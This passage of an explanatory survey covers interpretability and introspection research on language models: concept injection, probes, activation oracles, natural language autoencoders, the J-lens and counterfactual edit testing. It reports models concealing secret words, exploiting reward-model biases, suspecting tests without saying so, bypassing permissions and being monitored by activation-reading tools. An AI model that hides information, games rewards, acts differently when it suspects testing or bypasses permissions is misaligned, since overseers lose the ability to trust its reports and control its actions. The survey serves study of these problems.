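Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had more success with identification when they had Qwen choose from a numbered list of nine concepts. With the best prompt, its internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). It identified programming 99.9 per cent of the time and death 89 per cent, but never cats or bread. The vector was no longer active and the answer was a number in a shuffled list, so the model wasn't simply producing a word that the vector had made more likely. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and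 Mahowald's point that this shows only that traces of the concept persist, not that the model recognizes them as an injected thought.

### Oddities that come from the prompt

In an ordinary injection experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt is unusual but nobody alters the activations. The prompt begins with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "The key to happiness is sushi".

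When Gemma 3 27B had to report either an injection or no injection, it reported an injection in 10.9 per cent of real injection trials, 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials and none of the normal trials. Without the gaslight condition, the results would have looked like a modest ability to detect injections with no false positives.

The choice may have been unfair, because a prompt that emphasizes sushi also, in a sense, puts a thought into the model's mind. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40.2 per cent of the real injections as injections and 37.6 per cent as prompt manipulation. It classified 55.0 per cent of the gaslight trials as normal. No model that could detect injections in the simpler test could reliably distinguish them from prompt manipulation.

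These experiments may not have involved the mechanism that Macar and colleagues studied. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, and reported results for layers between 2 and 8. Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network, and Macar and colleagues got their best results with the same Gemma model at layer 37. An injection at layer 2 passes through nearly the whole network, so by the middle layers its effect may be much like that of unusual text.

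Still, the circuit evidence doesn't resolve this objection, because it comes from comparing injections with normal trials. Some of the evidence carriers respond to particular subjects in ordinary text. A prompt that repeatedly brought up granite would presumably activate the geology carriers too, and might suppress the gates just as an injection does. Researchers could test this by recording the gates during gaslight trials. If the gates' activity stayed high, the circuit would be detecting something specific to injections.

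Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even passing the test with three options would not show that a model performs second-order computation. They also don't claim that a real monitor would have to know where a state came from. A person can be aware of a sudden craving for sushi without knowing whether an advertisement caused it.

### From a foreign vector to an ordinary answer

Concept injection shows that an internal state absent from the text can affect what a model says about itself. In some models, the effect is too specific to be explained by a general bias towards "yes" alone. This is better evidence that a model is reading its present internal state than any result it could have produced by rerunning the computation. But the model would never have the injected state in normal use, and most of the evidence suggests that it reports that the state is unusual more reliably than it reports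 the state's content.

Unlike noticing a planted concept, explaining an answer requires the model to identify what led to that answer. When the doctor suggests acid reflux, her suggestion enters through the prompt and produces the activations that such a prompt normally produces, so a circuit that responds to unusual activity might not react, even if her suggestion completely determined the diagnosis. If the circuit did react, the model would still have to identify the suggestion, rather than the symptoms, as the cause of the diagnosis.

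One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary explanation. He gave a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the reply himself with a random, unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

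The model was therefore using its earlier activations, as well as the visible text, to judge whether the word was its own. It may have read a stored intention, or it may have worked out afresh what it would have said, using activations that now made "bread" more likely. Either method would let a model distinguish its own words from words someone else had inserted into its response.

Even so, the model explained why it said "bread" by making up a connection between the sentence and the word, when the real cause was the injection. In one case it offered a reason and then backed away from it as too far-fetched. A model can thus use information about its internal state to decide whether it intended an answer and still confabulate the reason for that answer.

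A more direct test would use a normal influence, such as the doctor's suggestion. Researchers could leave the suggestion in the prompt but remove its effect from the activations that determine the diagnosis. If the model then stopped citing the suggestion as a reason, its explanation would depend on more than the text of the prompt. Researchers would also have to check that removing the effect hadn't just made the model less likely to mention acid reflux in any context.

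## Reading a model's internal states with probes and translators

The doctor doesn't have to rely on the model's own account to find out whether her suggestion swayed the diagnosis. Anyone who can run the model can record its activations and look for traces of the suggestion there. A recording is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have built tools that turn such lists into words. Some of these tools start as copies of the model they read, which raises the question of whether their output counts as the model explaining itself.

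### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, which estimates from an activation vector h whether some property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability, w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. To build a probe for Spanish, researchers run the model on passages in Spanish and in other languages and record the activations at one layer. They then adjust w and b by gradient descent until p is high for the Spanish passages and low for the rest. The model's own weights stay fixed.

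Suppose h had only three numbers, and training gave w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. For a new passage with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w·h is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1, so p is 0.73 and the probe classifies the passage as Spanish. For a passage with h = (0.5, 1, 1), the total is −1.25 and p is 0.22.

Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. Barez and colleagues say this work produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but they warn that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

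A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use. Suppose a tiny network's output is y = 3h₁ + 0h₂, and h₂ happens to be 1 for Spanish passages and 0 for all others. A probe that reads h₂ will identify Spanish passages every time, although h₂ has no effect on the output. To find out whether the network uses h₂, researchers have to change it and see whether y changes. In a real model, they change the activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, since any large change might disrupt the model.

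In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with several different tasks. They could read the word "Spanish" from the activations about equally often in every task. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

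Continuing a Spanish passage requires information about its language, so the model must have used some other representation for that task. A probe trained to detect Spanish could pick up either representation. Even a successful intervention therefore shows only that a particular representation matters for a particular task.

### From yes-or-no answers to sentences

A probe can find only properties that researchers thought to look for, and each property needs its own training data. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, instead use a language model to describe the activations. The experimenter copies an activation vector into a new run of the model, in place of a word in a prompt that asks for a description, and the model continues the text.

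These methods involve no training, but LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, trains the model to answer questions about activations. They generated conversations in which an instruction told the assistant, for example, to act like a pirate. Because they knew the instruction, they knew the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer a much wider range of questions. An *activation oracle* receives a prompt with a question and a placeholder for each recorded activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the recorded vector v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

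h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In most examples, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones. This task needs no labels, so any text can serve as training data.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original model, but tested them on fine-tuned versions that concealed information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier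 method. However, in one of the three tests of this kind, the oracle did worse than simply starting the user's message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, which needs no access to activations.

An oracle might also succeed without learning anything about the model's processing. If it can reconstruct the input text from the activations, it can answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and finds faults in the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task.

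Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked it for details such as the person's favourite food. With open-weight models, it answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent. So the oracles were getting some information that wasn't in the text. But when asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly. Perhaps the oracles did worse because a model doesn't retrieve a person's favourite food until someone asks about it.

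The oracles also make frequent wrong guesses, partly because their training never taught them to express uncertainty.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Oracle training needs examples with known answers, but nobody knows everything that an activation contains. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) avoid this problem by testing whether a description holds enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train them as follows:

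1. Make two copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* will turn activations into text, and the *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, will turn text back into activations.
2. Give both copies some practice. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes notes on what a model would be "thinking" at the end of each. Fine-tuning teaches the verbalizer to produce the notes from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the notes.
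3. Take a new activation h. The verbalizer writes a description of it, and the reconstructor uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ.
4. Measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

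If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the NLA's average error is 3, the score is 0.7. The practice stage typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

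The reward doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text turned to gibberish while the score kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

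They also tested whether the descriptions named anything that affected the model's output. Given a line of verse about someone who sees a carrot and has "to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally finished the couplet with a starving rabbit. The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

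A vector made from the word "mouse" might simply make that word more likely, so another experiment is more convincing. A prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit didn't mention any number it could give.

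### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one of these conversations, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model answered. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that some examples had prompts that had been translated into English but responses that were still in the original language.

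In another case, testers asked the model to solve a sum using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and later drew on that result. A separate trace of the features behind the answer supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive.

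They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, by sampling 50 tokens from each response and checking whether any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses had such a description, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicion more often than the descriptions mentioned it, so NLAs can miss something that the model states openly.

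NLAs also helped with the model that exploits a reward model's biases. The output of its introspection adapter described many habits but never the aim behind them. Investigator agents using an NLA could identify that aim without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible, but they didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. Its explanations mentioned reward models when it read a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not when it read one two thirds of the way through.

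The descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors did not become rarer as reconstruction improved, perhaps because a false detail can still be useful. Naming the wrong chronicle still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history, and deleting false claims related to the text reduced reconstruction quality more than deleting unrelated false claims. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

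Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They can't directly check a claim that the model suspects a test, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether these claims become rarer when the prompts look less like tests.

### Words the model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues found the directions for "Spanish" and "French" with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It improves on the logit lens, which treats the layers it skips as if they did nothing. The J-lens estimates what those layers do on average:

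J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

J is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream when one number at the earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers average over 1,000 texts and include effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W · J · h

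where W is the network's final matrix and h is the activation at the earlier layer. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and W makes the first the score for "spider" and the second the score for "ant". If h is (1, 3), the logit lens favours "ant". But if the later layers on average exchange the two numbers, Jh is (3, 1) and the J-lens favours "spider".

J is an average over many contexts, so it picks out the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a combination of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and call the set of all such combinations the *J-space*.

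They found that the model can report what its J-space contains. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors, like those used for concept injection, into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of each vector's variance. Yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally strong swap of the remainder.

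The model can also partly control these contents. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "orange". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in its J-space at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. As in Lindsey's experiment with aquariums, telling the model to ignore a concept had the same effect, but weaker.

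The same words can be steps in reasoning that the model does not write out. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the model must first identify the animal. The lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials.

This work also helps explain how the model reports injected concepts. The attention step consists of many parallel units called heads, some of which are especially good at carrying J-space contents from one token to another. Switching off the most specialized 1 per cent of heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

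Most of the model's processing takes place outside the J-space. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers repeatedly removed the ten strongest directions across many layers, the model failed nearly all the multi-step questions but did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and grammar judgements.

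### The nearest thing to an explicit account

Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires information about how many characters each line contains. While it does this, no numbers appear in its J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear there, and Claude might answer "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changes that answer to "65" but not where Claude breaks its lines.

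In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the line length was already knowledge in the system, and the question made it knowledge to the system. The model could then use it for other purposes, such as giving the first letter of the number. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, a child takes years to do something like this and keeps the result, while the model does it within a single reply.

The J-space is probably the closest thing anyone has found to an explicit internal account, but it mainly shows what the model is processing, not why it gives an answer. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related. In the doctor's case, the J-space might contain both "reflux" and "suggestion" without revealing whether one led to the other. To find out, researchers would have to change the contents and see whether the diagnosis changed.

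Some of the contents seem to concern the model's own activity. When the model was told not to think about something while copying a sentence, that thing usually appeared in its J-space anyway. A word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of these trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent for the same model before chat training. The model seems to be noticing its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself might have produced the words.

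Even when such a reaction is present, the model may not report it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model choose between two options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then began its next reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active in the J-space, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option, so someone reading only the argument would have got its preference wrong.

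The paper compares the J-space to the *global workspace*, a theory that information becomes conscious when a shared store makes it available to many processes in the brain. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, finds several close similarities, discusses their limits and proposes further tests. It distinguishes global availability from self-monitoring, a system's capacity to gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning. Most of the J-space experiments concern availability. Explaining one's own answers also requires self-monitoring, for which there is much less evidence.

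The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he thinks the paper dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany reportability. This criticism has some merit, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, so they were likely to affect what the model reports. But it was less predictable that they would also carry unspoken steps of reasoning. Swapping a step such as "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the direction for "spider" didn't merely encode the answer.

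Hoel also points out that the logit lens already reveals much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues concede in the paper. But in at least one case, the model that exploits a reward model's biases, the J-lens found "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens found neither. Hoel also objects that Gurnee and colleagues chose the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the results, and they largely accept this.

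Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question. Anthropic did not claim that it is, as Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, though many readers thought the company had.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network, and some readings from later layers also make no sense. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to token positions with unreliable sensitivities. They grouped similar activations, estimated a separate table for each group, and gave little weight to the poor groups. The resulting lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

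### Whether a translation is the model's own explanation

The contents of the J-space belong to the model in a clear sense, because its later layers use them. A verbalizer's text is less clearly the model's own. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, but training changes it, it runs separately, and the original model never receives the text. Similarly, a radiologist's report can be accurate and depend on the state of the patient's body without being the patient's own account.

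Starting as a copy of the model it describes probably helps the verbalizer, as it helped the explainers that Li and colleagues trained to describe features, but it also makes some results ambiguous. The model that exploits a reward model's biases had learned about them from documents describing an invented Oxford study. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named that study, although the NLA's training data never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA training drew out what the model had learned. But the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, including what it had learned about the study, so the name could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

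A verbalizer that started from the original model would help to separate these possibilities, because it would never have learned about the study. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles also started from the original models, so their successes in reading the fine-tuned models are better evidence that the information was in the activations. But they succeeded with the secret words less than a quarter of the time.

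An investigator may prefer a translator to the model's own account because a model asked afterwards whether it suspected a test can reread the conversation and reach a new conclusion, or lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer has less room to reach new conclusions because it receives only one activation. They also argue that it may report honestly even when the target model would not, because its reward depends on describing that activation fully. They are wary of asking a translator specific questions. When they turned NLAs into oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. A verbalizer receives no question that could suggest an explanation, but it can still invent one.

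The need for such tools is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now monitors deployed models with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence, and in one test by other researchers, tools of this kind did not help predict how a model would behave.

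## Explaining answers by experimenting on the input

The doctor can find out whether her suggestion swayed the diagnosis by deleting it and asking again, without looking inside the model or asking it for reasons. She needs several answers to each version because sampling can produce a different diagnosis each time. Suppose the diagnosis is acid reflux in 24 of 30 replies with her suggestion and in 9 of 30 without it. Then her suggestion raised the rate of that diagnosis by 50 percentage points.

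In tests with planted hints, researchers used the same kind of experiment to find the correct answers, but they already knew which part of the input to remove. When a model does something odd in an ordinary conversation, someone first has to guess what caused it. Language models can now do much of this guessing and testing.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Researchers can also use edited inputs to test an explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed judging explanations by their *counterfactual simulatability*, or how well they let people infer the model's answers to related inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, we should expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

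In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

Their main measure is precision:

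precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (all inferences)

Readers make an inference only when the explanation implies an answer to the new question. On yes-or-no questions, the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80 per cent. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations people like may not make the explanations more informative.

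Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured predictions both with and without the explanation. They had 18 models judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked other models to predict the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. Their score is

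NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and a₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is 0.3, because the explanation has removed 30 per cent of the errors. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues attribute this partly to self-knowledge. The advantage could also arise if a model uses the same beliefs about heart disease to judge a patient and to write an explanation. The explanation would then fit the model's answers to similar cases even if the model had not examined how it reached its first answer.

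Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation was based on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

### Finding the cause of an odd answer

Questions about patients in a table have only a few features to vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, introduced a method for open-ended conversations, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

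1. *Sample.* Give the target model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a single response.
3. *Investigate.* Have an agent edit the prompt, collect new responses and measure how often the behaviour now occurs. The agent tries 5 to 15 edits, including some that test rival explanations.
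4. *Verify.* Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which computes

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

Math.random() produces a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If max is 10 and min is 2, the function generates a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma said the result would be between 2 and 9, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30.

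The agent's other edits made the cause clearer:

| Version of the function | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original names, max and min | 87% |
| a and b | 3% |
| a and min | 17% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| upper and lower | 57% |
| range and offset | 20% |
| max and min, with a comment explaining what each does | 73% |
| max and min, without the rest of the script | 93% |

The error is common only when both names suggest the limits of a range. The rest of the script can't be the cause, since Gemma made the error just as often without it.

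CHIVE can also catch false reasons in a model's written reasoning. A user asked Qwen3 8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first, and gave the show's popularity as a reason. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Position also influenced the shoppers who compared identical stockings for Nisbett and Wilson, but they gave reasons that seemed more plausible than position.

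Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. They don't use the agent's explanations for this, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the measured effects into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard anything in between.

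This gap helps to keep chance from deciding the label. If a behaviour occurs half the time in both versions, the difference between two batches of 30 responses has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points, so a difference of 50 points would almost never arise by chance. For training data, Karvonen and colleagues used batches of 10, which raises the standard deviation to 22 points and makes wrong labels more likely.

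Each investigation cost about $1.90 for the evaluation data and $0.90 for the training data, excluding the cost of running the target model. One training set of 28,330 investigations cost about $26,000.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim about an edit, and asked it for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs the model could also use one of the tools up to five times. They repeated the test with two other models as predictors.

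The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
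| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Yet all three kinds of tool had helped investigators find habits that researchers had implanted by fine-tuning. Investigators can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, because an implanted habit often activates one. An ordinary mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, which the predictor can already see. The predictor needs to know whether that feature caused the behaviour.

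The tools rarely provided this information. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent).

Some descriptions were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it eliminated the behaviour.

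People sometimes defend these tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that investigators need much help coming up with hypotheses. They took four behaviours that earlier researchers had explained with NLAs, including Claude's tendency to answer English messages in Russian, and described them to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every behaviour, the correct cause was among each model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Choosing between guesses may be harder, and their evaluation tests this.

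Samuel Marks, a co-author of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, considers the test fair and the result a negative sign for the tools, but he doesn't think it tested their most promising use. In a comment on the paper, he argues that the tools are most likely to help where good edits are hard to make. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model refrained from seriously harming someone only because it suspected it was being tested. They would need to vary how realistic the situation seems, but it is hard to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone.

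Even then, a reading of the activations may not answer the causal question. Anthropic's published model assessments include statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out in Anthropic's summary of the study that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions without viewing the bypass as legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

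### Training models on the outcomes

The experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to read one of their own conversations and a claim about an edit, then answer yes or no.

Earlier training of this kind had mostly used planted hints, and the benefits didn't always extend to other questions. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let another model predict their answers to edited questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

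Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models. Opus investigated the smaller one, Qwen3 8B, while the larger one, with 397 billion parameters, investigated itself. The researchers included self-investigation because a model trained on Opus's work might just be learning Opus's knowledge. Developers of the strongest models also have no stronger model to investigate them. The larger Qwen could investigate successfully for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

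Although the training did not target planted hints, both models became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. The table gives approximate accuracies; guessing would score 50 per cent. The user's opinion was about who was at fault in a Reddit story.

| Model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
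| Qwen3 8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | Cue in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Cue in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered that the hint mattered, and the larger one usually answered that it didn't. The larger model still answered "no" too often after training, so its accuracy understates how well its probabilities separated cases where the hint mattered from cases where it didn't.

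Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims about simulated conversations from an automated testing tool. Their AUROC scores on these claims were within 0.03 of Opus's. When Karvonen and colleagues added back claims they had filtered out for reasons such as a vague cause, the trained models did slightly better than Opus.

This improvement doesn't seem to depend on a model's privileged access to itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with examples of Llama's. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true.

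Li and colleagues had used the same pair of models and found that each was better at explaining itself. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest the advantage may be fragile, or that models may need more data before it appears on such varied questions. Response length may also matter. If the advantage comes from internal rerunning, we would expect it to disappear for responses of several hundred words, as it did for the longer outputs in *Looking Inward*.

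Users would benefit more from a model that could name a cause they hadn't thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models to write full explanations, listing causes and the experiments that supported or refuted each one. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger Qwen became better at citing the hint as a cause only when it had mattered, and its accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent. The smaller Qwen didn't improve.

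On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations often described effects incorrectly but in confident terms. Before training, the explanations hadn't helped. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, got positive results, perhaps because a judgement about a few features of a patient is easier to explain than an odd response to a long message.

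### Running the edit instead of imagining it

Self-investigation works only if the model runs the edited input, because models often guess wrong about what an edit would do. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to change a case so that their own prediction would flip, such as from a low income to a high one. On the income data, 97 per cent of the changes worked, but most were larger than necessary. When the prediction had to flip to a higher house price, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest size and the most rooms and floors that the data allowed. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models succeeded only 36 per cent of the time on the income data.

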